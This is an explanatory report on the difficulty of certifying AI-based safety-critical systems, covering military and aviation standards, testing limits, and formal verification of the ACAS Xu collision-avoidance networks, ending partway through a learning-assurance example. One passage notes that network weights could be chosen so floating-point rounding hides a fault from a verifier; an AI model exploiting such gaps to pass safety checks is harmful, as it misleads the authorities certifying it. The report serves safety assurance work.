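# Why AI systems are hard to certify as safe: complex designs, changing environments and human operators

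## What safety certification asks for, and three reasons AI strains it

Safety certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A civil aviation regulator certifies an airliner before it carries passengers, and military authorities make comparable decisions before a weapon or combat aircraft reaches the units that will operate it. In both cases, the authority judges the engineers' evidence: their analysis of what could go wrong, their record of how they designed the system, and their test results.

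Systems that contain AI weaken this evidence in three ways. First, much of their behaviour comes from learned components, which developers fit to data or simulated experience instead of programming line by line, and nobody can trace that behaviour back to a written statement of what the component should do. Second, their operating environment keeps changing after the authority has approved them. Third, their safety often depends on people who supervise the machine or are supervised by it, and these people may not act as the safety analysis assumed. Older automation also has the last two problems.

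Safety certification allows some risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates in that setting, so the same aircraft can face different limits in commercial and military use. Mature certification methods work very well. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

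Safety assurance provides grounds for confidence that a system is acceptably safe. It starts with a specification, which states what the system must do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification captures what people need in actual use. In many industries, the developer then assembles a safety case, or assurance case, which is a structured argument linking claims about safety to the evidence for them. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the reader of such a case as a knowledgeable expert who doubts the system. Pilots and weapon operators don't need to follow the argument themselves, as long as the process by which experts accept it is trustworthy.

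### Military systems: severity, probability and control

The main text for American military systems is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers know as MIL-STD-882E. The safety team first lists the hazards it can find. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to an accident, such as a fuel line that can chafe through or a display that can freeze. The team then rates each hazard for severity and probability. Severity runs from Negligible to Catastrophic, which covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment or a loss of at least $10 million. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million.

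A matrix converts each pair of ratings into a risk level. A Catastrophic hazard is High risk if the accident is Frequent, Probable or Occasional, and still Medium risk if the accident is Improbable. Designers can remove the hazard from the scale only by eliminating it, and the standard does not count training, warnings or protective equipment as elimination. A designated authority must formally accept the remaining risks before the system exposes anyone to them.

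Software does not fit this scheme. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the history of similar valves, but a team usually writes software for a single application, and no such history exists. For software, then, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hardware. Severity and control together give a criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
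|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it controls hardware, with no assured way to detect an error and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: it controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or it displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: another controller must complete its commands, and each hazard has independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
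| 4. Influential: it informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on them | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the depth of analysis and testing the developer must carry out. At index 1, the developer analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and runs in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, index 3 also drops the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety tests. None of this yields a failure rate. The rationale is that careful work leaves fewer faults, which is plausible, but the standard does not quantify this effect.

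Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, examined how this scheme applies to learned software components. If a component's failure could be Catastrophic and it falls in control category 1 or 2, its index is 1 and the developer must analyze its code, which these Navy engineers think is likely impossible for a learned function. They advise reducing the software's control until it reaches category 3, where index 2 applies. This requires independent safeguards, and they concede that in many applications the AI may be the only part of the system that reviews the data and decides.

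They also warned that the lack of guidance on AI would prevent certification. But under the standard, if the developer has not completed the index 1 tasks, the program manager is told that the software's contribution to risk is High, and must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk. A learned component can therefore reach the accepting authority as a High risk with little analysis behind it, rather than being refused.

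No new edition of the standard seems to have changed this. Change 1, of September 2023, added provisions on harm to civilians, and the list of changes in Hales (2023), *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, does not include the software tables. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. A successor, 882F, was to follow only if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. A Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement dated 1 May 2026 still cites 882E.

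### Airliners: requirements, code and coverage

Airliner software falls under a different document, DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Aviation regulators accept it as a way of showing that airborne software meets their rules. This process also starts with severity. A safety assessment of the aircraft identifies the worst outcome a software fault could contribute to, and that outcome sets the software's level, from A (catastrophe) to E (no effect on safety).

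At the demanding levels, developers write high-level requirements, refine them into requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They record the links between requirements, code and tests, so a reviewer can trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

Developers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that those tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B also requires them to take every branch in both directions. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a warning might sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Two tests, one with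 the warning and one without, cover both branches. MC/DC needs three: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the first fails, and one in which only the second fails. The saving over testing every combination grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

When a coverage check finds code that no requirements-based test reached, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that no requirement calls for. The check assumes that a program's branches determine its behaviour, but in a neural network the numerical parameters do, and almost any input runs all of the code.

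### Why testing alone cannot settle the matter

Testing the finished system cannot replace this paperwork at the level of safety that aviation demands, because convincing results would require an impractical amount of testing.

Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn). A tester who has seen none can say with 95 per cent confidence that λ is no higher than ln 20 / n, or about 3/n, because at any higher rate that probability would be below 0.05. After a thousand hours without a failure, the tester can therefore claim only that the system fails no more than about once in 330 hours.

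The customary target for a failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner is no more than about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 342 years. One failure during the test raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software, strictly speaking, restarts the count.

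Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two researchers at NASA, built on this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They showed that two ways to reduce the testing don't work for failure rates this low. The first is to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers fix faults, but a reliable extrapolation would itself require an impossible amount of testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in ten thousand, and fail independently, they fail together on only one in a hundred million. However, experiments had found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent, and measuring this overlap precisely enough takes as much testing as measuring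 the failure rate directly.

Service experience builds up faster than test hours because large fleets fly a great deal, but it comes after the decision to certify, and engineers can misread it. Kroll and Berzins warn that the dangerous conditions may not have arisen yet. Operators can also drift slightly outside the safe limits, come to no harm, and conclude that doing so was safe.

Certification therefore relies on evidence about the design, which can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In an example from Kroll and Berzins, requests reach a computer no closer together than a stated interval. If the hardware does not fail, engineers can show that a suitable design answers each request within a stated time, even in the worst case. This guarantee holds for every sequence of requests that respects the interval, but not if requests come faster.

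### A specification that exists only in the data

A safety argument needs a statement of what the system should do and a design that someone can reason about. A learned component may have neither. Its developers choose data and a training objective, which is a measure of error to reduce. An algorithm then adjusts the component's parameters, which can number in the millions or billions in a large neural network, until the error is small. Kroll and Berzins call the resulting specification inductively defined, meaning that the data imply it and nobody has written it down. Engineers verify a component by comparing its behaviour with a specification, so it is unclear what they should verify a learned component against.

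Developers can and should write requirements for the whole vehicle, for example that it must detect every pedestrian within fifty metres. But as the National Academies point out, it is not clear how anyone would specify, in terms a program can use, that an image contains a car. Developers therefore cannot translate such requirements into the design.

So the training examples have to serve as the specification, and they never cover every case. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the component will give intermediate answers, which some learning algorithms do not reliably do. The examples may also contain the wrong pattern. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. In a sense the system met its specification, because the snow was in the pictures that served as the specification.

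Learned systems are also harder to repair. A programmer who finds a faulty branch in ordinary code can correct it. Kroll and Berzins note that failures in many learned systems cannot be fixed one case at a time, and that engineers must judge performance in the aggregate. A good average can hide failures on less common cases. For example, a system that identifies aircraft parts, and mostly receives parts from aeroplanes, could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well.

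Engineers can still sometimes verify a learned component by putting bounds around it and showing that any behaviour inside the bounds is safe, although the proof then rests on assumptions that are themselves hard to validate. Kroll and Berzins also think that reliance on data can make validation easier to improve, because engineers can question how the data was collected and labelled, whereas the assumptions in a hand-built model tend to be hidden in its rules. Reliance on data mainly weakens verification, which is much of the work that both MIL-STD-882E and DO-178C require.

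The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that machine-learning components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use. Their statistical basis gives too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in every condition they encounter. The committee compared an error rate of 5 per cent, which is excellent on the ImageNet image-recognition test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that engineers can achieve for critical subsystems. It judged the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

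The comparison is loose, because the first figure measures wrong labels per picture and the second measures failures of a subsystem. A car's camera also takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. If the errors were independent, seven pictures with a 5 per cent error rate would all be mislabelled less than once in a billion times. But errors in successive pictures of one person in the same bad light are not independent, so Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies again.

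The committee recommends accepting that perception will make mistakes and designing the rest of the system around them. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, for example, should slow down and approach until it can. For the learned parts, the National Academies want engineers to specify how much training data they need and along which dimensions it must vary, and a separate team to collect its own data for verification. This would restore some discipline to the process, but testers would still have to discover how the trained system behaves, because the engineers would have specified only its training data.

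### The three difficulties and the assumptions they break

Certification assumes that engineers can trace a system's behaviour from its requirements, through its design, to the parts that produce it. AI designs are too complex for anyone to do this. Without that tracing, evidence about the design cannot replace the billions of hours of test flying that nobody will do. The problem grows with the number of learned parts. In the typical self-driving car that the National Academies describe, perception alone uses eight vision components, which feed other modules that developers may also have trained on data. Engineers cannot inspect a large network to find the gaps in its training.

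A changing environment breaks the assumption that a system will be used in conditions like those in which engineers gathered their evidence. Developers describe the expected conditions in an operational design domain, which sets out the places, weather, traffic and tasks the system is intended for. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test the system and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training data included few examples from part of the domain, because a simulation differed from reality, or because cases that used to be rare have become common. Kroll and Berzins imagine a targeting system that its developers test on land in a temperate zone and that a navy then uses near deserts, where dust clouds are frequent. In war, an adversary may also cause the shift deliberately, for example by fielding a vehicle that appears in no training image.

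The system can even change its own environment. Kroll and Berzins describe software that recommends maintenance steps for an engine. Technicians follow the recommendations, and the records of their work then support the same recommendations, so nobody finds out whether less maintenance would have worked as well.

Developers could add a detector that recognises when the system has left its domain or met something new. Such a detector usually depends on learned components and also makes errors. Estimating its error rate requires a representative sample of the new situations it will meet, and the National Academies say that nobody can test whether a sample is representative before deployment. Some of the evidence a certification authority would want is therefore available only after it has decided whether to approve the system.

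The committee proposes that engineers continually collect the novel cases and retrain the system. Each round of retraining changes the system that the authority approved. MIL-STD-882E provides for change by requiring the program office to track hazards throughout a system's life and the proper authority to accept any revised risk. It is much less certain that this procedure could keep pace with frequent retraining.

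The common answer to both difficulties is to put a person in charge. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve or make each decision. In a human-on-the-loop system, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Human interaction then becomes a difficulty because certification assumes that this person will notice a failure, understand it and correct it in time. Kroll and Berzins cite a large literature in which supervisors of automated systems often do none of these. Interfaces confuse them, frequent alarms wear down their attention, and their skills fade for lack of practice. Some also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Studies have found that people rate advice from a machine below advice from a person, regardless of its quality, but follow the machine's advice more often.

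Even trained, experienced operators can misread the signals from their own equipment. Kroll and Berzins give two fatal examples, the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and the collision at sea of the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017. More capable automation tends to make the job harder, because the same few people must watch over more behaviour while having less to do with any of it. The presence of a human operator is therefore weak evidence of safety. The analyst has to establish whether that person can recognise a degraded system and has the time and means to override it.

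The military standard ranks the ways of reducing a risk from most to least effective: eliminate the hazard, alter the design, add engineered safeguards, add warning devices, and rely on signs, procedures and training. Under the standard, developers should avoid using the last group alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. If a developer cannot analyse a learned component and appoints a trained supervisor to catch its mistakes, the developer has to prove the system safe through the supervisor instead of the code, using a safeguard near the bottom of that list.

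## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Every second it takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and advises its own aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn and how sharply. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which engineers are developing to succeed TCAS, the system all large airliners must carry today. In an early prototype, neural networks replaced the table of numbers that ACAS Xu relies on, and researchers have since often used these networks to test methods of proving a learned component safe.

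The ACAS Xu networks are relatively easy to prove things about. They are tiny by current standards, their inputs are a handful of numbers instead of camera images, and the table they approximate gives an answer for every situation in which they can be used. Any difficulties in proving things about them are likely to be worse for a component without these advantages.

### From one table to 45 networks

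The designers of ACAS Xu treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities. They assigned penalties to collisions and disruptive alerts, and a computer calculated a score for every advisory in every situation. Seven variables describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

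The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. In flight, it looks up the nearest situation in the table and issues the advisory with the best score.

The ACAS Xu score table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, but it still held five scores for each of 120 million situations and took up over 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this is too large for the computers already certified for aircraft, which could fit a table under 120 MB, and that certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Partly to avoid certifying new hardware, engineers turned to a learned component, which had no precedent in certified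 safety-critical avionics.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, described the first version in 2016. It was a single network trained to reproduce the table's scores, with 600,000 parameters occupying 2.4 MB. An ordinary measure of error did not work well, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72 to 74 per cent to between 90 and 94 per cent. Across all the situations in the table, the network's preferred advisory differed from the table's in about 2 per cent.

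Calculating a score with the single network took about 50 times as long as reading it from the table. With up to 30 intruders nearby and uncertain sensor readings, the system may need hundreds of these calculations within one second. To save time, Julian and colleagues divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories, and trained a small network on each part. The system then needed only one small network for each situation and ran slightly faster than the table.

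Julian and colleagues compared the table and the networks in 10 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.47 in 10,000 with the table and 1.85 in 10,000 with the first set of 45 networks. Two changes to the training data lowered the networks' figure to 1.45, slightly better than the table's, although the networks reversed the direction of a turn more often. A network can perform better than the table it was trained to imitate because its scores change smoothly between the table's grid points, whereas the table uses the nearest point. But these figures are averages over simulated encounters, and Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

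### Why coverage and traceability say little

DO-178C relies on traceability and structural coverage, which reveal little about the short program that runs an ACAS Xu network. For each neuron, the program multiplies the values from the previous layer by the neuron's weights, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is active when its total is positive and inactive when the ReLU sets the total to zero.

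A network with two neurons is enough to show why coverage fails. It takes an input x between −1 and 1 and calculates:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the absolute value of x. Suppose y must never exceed 1. A tester tries x = 1. The first neuron is active, the second is inactive, and y is 1, which meets the requirement. This test runs every line of the program and both outcomes of its only decision, so it achieves full structural coverage, even by the strictest measure in DO-178C.

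If training had produced a weight of −3 instead of −1 for the second neuron, the test at x = 1 would still give the same output and full coverage, but the output at x = −1 would be 3. Coverage does not reveal the faulty weight because it measures only how much of the code the test runs, and the code is identical in both networks.

Researchers have also proposed neural coverage measures, which record how thoroughly the tests have exercised a network's neurons. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that these measures give limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. A tester can activate every neuron at some point and still miss nearly all the combinations of active and inactive neurons. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits, although many of them can never occur.

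A network's advisories are also harder to trace. With a table, an engineer can find the entry behind an advisory and the calculation that produced it. In a network, each weight affects the scores in many situations. Julian and colleagues saw this when they removed connections from the single large network to make it faster. Removing 40 per cent made little difference, but removing 60 per cent doubled the error rate and changed advisories scattered across the whole range of situations. No weight corresponds to a rule such as "turn right if the intruder comes from the left", so a reviewer cannot trace such a rule to a particular weight.

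### How Reluplex proves a property

A different approach is to prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in some region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for the ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 neurons in six layers. The paper's program, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the network breaks the requirement. If the program proves that none exists, the requirement holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region.

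For the two-neuron network, the search is for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y greater than 1. The ReLUs are what make this difficult. Once the program assumes that a particular neuron is active or inactive, its ReLU becomes a simple linear formula. With all the ReLUs out of the way, the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities, can finish the job. Two neurons give four cases:

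| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs that fit | Output | Can it exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | No |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | No |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 0 | No |

(At exactly zero, a neuron fits either description.) No case contains a counterexample, which proves the requirement. If the second weight were −3, the output in the second row would be −3x, and the search would find a counterexample such as x = −1.

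A third neuron would split each of the four cases in two, making eight, and n neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network and every property.

Reluplex saves work by putting off the division into cases. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate quantities and lets them temporarily break the ReLU rule. Suppose it has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5. It sets y to 0.5, then sets h₁ to 0.5 to match, and then x to 0.5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and outputs zero, as the rule requires. All the values are consistent, so the search has succeeded without splitting any neuron into cases.

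In a larger network, repairing one neuron can break others. Reluplex splits a neuron only after it has repaired that neuron five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons, which often settles whether they are active. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the rest. Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries within the limit of four hours each, while none of the five existing solvers tested solved more than three.

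They then checked ten properties. Some applied to most of the 45 networks and others to only one:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays within a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
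| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
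| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

The researchers judged the failure of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. In effect, they decided that the requirement was wrong. Whether a requirement is right is a question of validation, which no proof about the network can answer. The failure of property 8, however, exposed a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also shown. The remedy was to retrain the network, after which engineers would have to repeat any proof they had already completed for it.

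The successful proofs also cover less than their short descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. Property 5 applies at 250 to 400 feet with no vertical separation. Researchers usually count anything under 500 feet with no vertical separation as a near mid-air collision, so this guarantee applies only after the system has already failed. Property 7 covers every distance, direction and speed that its network accepts, and it was the only property that Reluplex could not finish checking on any network.

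### Checking the networks together with the aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a collision depends on a sequence of them. The aircraft turns in response to an advisory, the turn changes the networks' inputs, and a second later a different network may issue the next advisory. Closed-loop verification checks this whole cycle.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) attempted to prove that the system avoids collisions across the full range of speeds and directions. The analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly. These conditions are easier than real flight, so a safe system should at least avoid collisions under them.

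Their method does not analyse the neurons at all. It rounds the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft to a grid before the networks receive them. The rounded system has a limited number of possible inputs, so a computer can simply run the networks on the ones that matter. To find out which ones matter, the method works backwards from a collision:

1. Take a small set of states in which the aircraft are in a near mid-air collision, and assume a last advisory.
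2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks at the grid points in that earlier set, and discard the points where they would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the points that remain.

If no points remain, the rounded system cannot reach that collision. If the search gets back to a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

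Bak and Tran divided the possible collisions into 1,267,200 sets. The search usually found a path to one of them in less than a minute. When they replayed the starting positions with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one of these encounters, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but still could not get clear. Giving the system a longer range might prevent this. In a second, more worrying encounter, an intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving out of its path, but the system's advisories turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran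 suspect that this jump caused the collision.

They also measured how often random simulation found collisions. For aircraft at the same altitude, they ran 150 million encounters in batches of 1.5 million and found about 17 collisions per batch. In all of these collisions the ownship was flying slower than about 450 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. A tester who relied on simulation could easily have concluded that a faster ownship was safe. When the aircraft's altitudes were converging, another 150 million simulations produced an average of only 0.07 collisions per batch.

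The search did prove the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than airliners cruise. The proof does not apply to the original networks. An operator could fly the rounded version, usually with a small loss of performance, and Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification because the rounded version behaves like a large lookup table.

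The collisions show a weakness in the usual measure, which compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce the total while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The collisions do not show that compression made ACAS Xu worse, because the networks came from an early prototype and the search did not cover the original table, which might have failed in some of the same encounters.

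### When the verifier rounds its numbers

A proof from a program like Reluplex also depends on the program's arithmetic. Computers normally store numbers in floating-point form, which has limited precision, and round the result of each calculation. A verifier can avoid rounding by using exact fractions, but Katz and colleagues say this makes the running time at least ten times as long, and a large network can require millions of steps. Reluplex therefore uses floating-point numbers. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. The researchers say these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

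Rounding can invalidate a proof about a neural network. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input, passes the sum through a ReLU, and then subtracts 100,000,000. For an input of 1, the exact answer is 1, and a verifier that uses 64-bit numbers will compute it correctly. In 32-bit arithmetic, which the ACAS Xu networks use, 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000, so the answer is 0. The verifier's proof that the output equals the input could therefore be correct in exact arithmetic but not hold for the program on the aircraft.

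Ordinary training seldom produces such extreme numbers, but someone could choose them to hide a fault from a verifier. Bak and Tran cite earlier work in which rounding made verifiers unsound, so they could declare a false property proven. Their own method largely avoids this problem by running the actual networks, but its calculations of aircraft motion still have limited precision. Certification therefore also requires someone to establish that the verifier is correct.

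### Keeping the table where the proof fails

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, found the ten properties insufficient for certification, partly because nobody had linked them to the standard for ACAS Xu. They used the table as the specification because it is already part of that standard, which answers Kroll and Berzins's question about what to verify a learned component against. Because the training data cover the whole table, they wanted the network to fit the data as closely as possible. Developers normally try to prevent too close a fit, since the network may then do badly on new cases.

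One design keeps the networks and adds a safety net, a small extract from the original table. Engineers divide the possible inputs into boxes, using the table's grid. For each box, they try to prove that the network can issue only advisories that the table also gives there. In flight, a checking module finds the box that contains the current situation. If the proof succeeded for that box, the network issues the advisory. Otherwise, the system reads the advisory from the extract. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simpler trusted component takes over when the main one might be unsafe.

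The proofs first use a fast tool, DeepPoly, to calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. If this range allows only permitted advisories, the box passes. DeepPoly checked the boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar program, Planet, then ran for 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly had not passed.

For the networks that Katz and colleagues had studied, the list of unproven boxes took up 974 kB, or about 40,000 boxes at 24 bytes each. Damour and colleagues also trained new networks, for which the list shrank to about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes. The combined system still saves nearly all the memory. In a presentation on the same design, Pagetti (2023) reported that using networks reduced memory from 4 GB to 3 MB. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later used ACAS Xu as a worked example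 of an assurance case for a future industrial standard.

This is the most convincing approach, because an unproven box no longer counts against the system. But the published proof covers only a small part of the problem. It assumes no vertical separation and fixes the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, on the grounds that these are usually the worst case. But many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship and a much faster intruder. There are 304,000 boxes with the speeds fixed and about 36.8 billion, 121,000 times as many, for the full range of inputs. At the same average time per box, the slow stage alone would take more than 600 years on the same equipment. Engineers could spread the work over many computers, but the calculation would still be very large.

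The proof also shows only that the combined system gives the same advice as the table. To find out whether that advice prevents collisions, engineers have to analyse the table together with the motion of the aircraft.

### How large a network can be

Each network that Katz and colleagues checked has only about 13,000 parameters, and one property of one network still took 50 hours.

The difficulty of verification depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters. In another experiment, Katz and colleagues tested whether any input close to a chosen point would change the network's advisory. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and about four hours when it could vary by 0.1. A verifier can therefore handle a larger network if the claim covers a smaller neighbourhood. Such a proof is less useful to a certification authority, which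 needs to know how the network behaves across the whole operational design domain.

Bak and Tran's rounding method works for networks of any size, as long as they have few inputs. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so no computer could run a network on all of them.

Newer work has not removed these limits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which covers the convolutional networks common in image recognition, still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that Reluplex could work on real networks. Zheng and colleagues (2026) report severe scaling problems when engineers apply formal verification directly to foundation models, the very large general-purpose networks now used in vehicles and robots. They recommend concentrating proofs on smaller components and the interfaces between them, where engineers can specify correct behaviour. A network that recognises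 pedestrians has no specification comparable to the complete table that defined correct behaviour for the ACAS Xu networks.

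## The planned aviation standard for machine-learned components

ED-324/ARP6983 is a planned aviation standard for machine-learned components. The ACAS Xu networks have a table that serves as their specification, but the standard would also cover components without one. Developers would document which data the component needs and why, show that they obtained it, and test the trained model on examples that were not used to train it. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, and SAE International, an American engineering society, are drafting the standard through a joint committee. They have not yet published it, so these details come from drafts and presentations and may change.

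### The gaps in existing standards

The committee, formed in 2019, first reviewed the standards that already existed. Its gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, appeared in 2021 and lists the concerns that a new standard would have to address. A later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reduces the gaps to three:

| Existing standards assume | With machine learning |
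|---|---|
| Engineers start from knowledge, which they express as requirements and models | Engineers start from data |
| People design software that other people can understand and audit | People cannot directly understand the model's design |
| Reviewers can trace source code to the functions it serves | A machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly to a function |

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes further concerns from the analysis. Gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour that conventional tests struggle to find. The ordinary equipment around a learned component also has to cope with outputs that are only probably right.

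The committee decided to keep the existing standards and add a layer between them. Engineers assess the safety of the whole aircraft in the usual way, and DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, still govern the programs and chips that run the model. The new layer covers the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need.

### Learning assurance, step by step

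The work in this layer, called learning assurance, aims to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform well on new examples) and be robust (keep performing when its inputs are noisy or unusual).

Engineers usually draw development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean added a second V for learning, making a W. In the committee's version, engineers train and check the model in a design V, then convert it to run on an aircraft and check it again in an implementation V.

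Three engineers at Airbus Defence and Space worked through the design V for a hypothetical camera system on a tanker aircraft. A neural network finds the receiving aircraft in the camera's images, to support automatic refuelling. With the implementation steps added, the process in de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, runs as follows:

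1. **Define the task and the operating domain.** The network must draw a box around any F-15 or F-16, under clear and cloudy skies, over sea and desert. The safety assessment finds that a failure would have minor effects at worst, so the component is level D.
2. **Refine the domain.** "Clear and cloudy" becomes four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. The network must also cope when the refuelling boom hides the receiver.
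3. **Derive data requirements.** Each lighting condition must supply 25 per cent of the images in the training set and the main test sets. Ten per cent of the images must show no aircraft, and no image may appear in more than one set.
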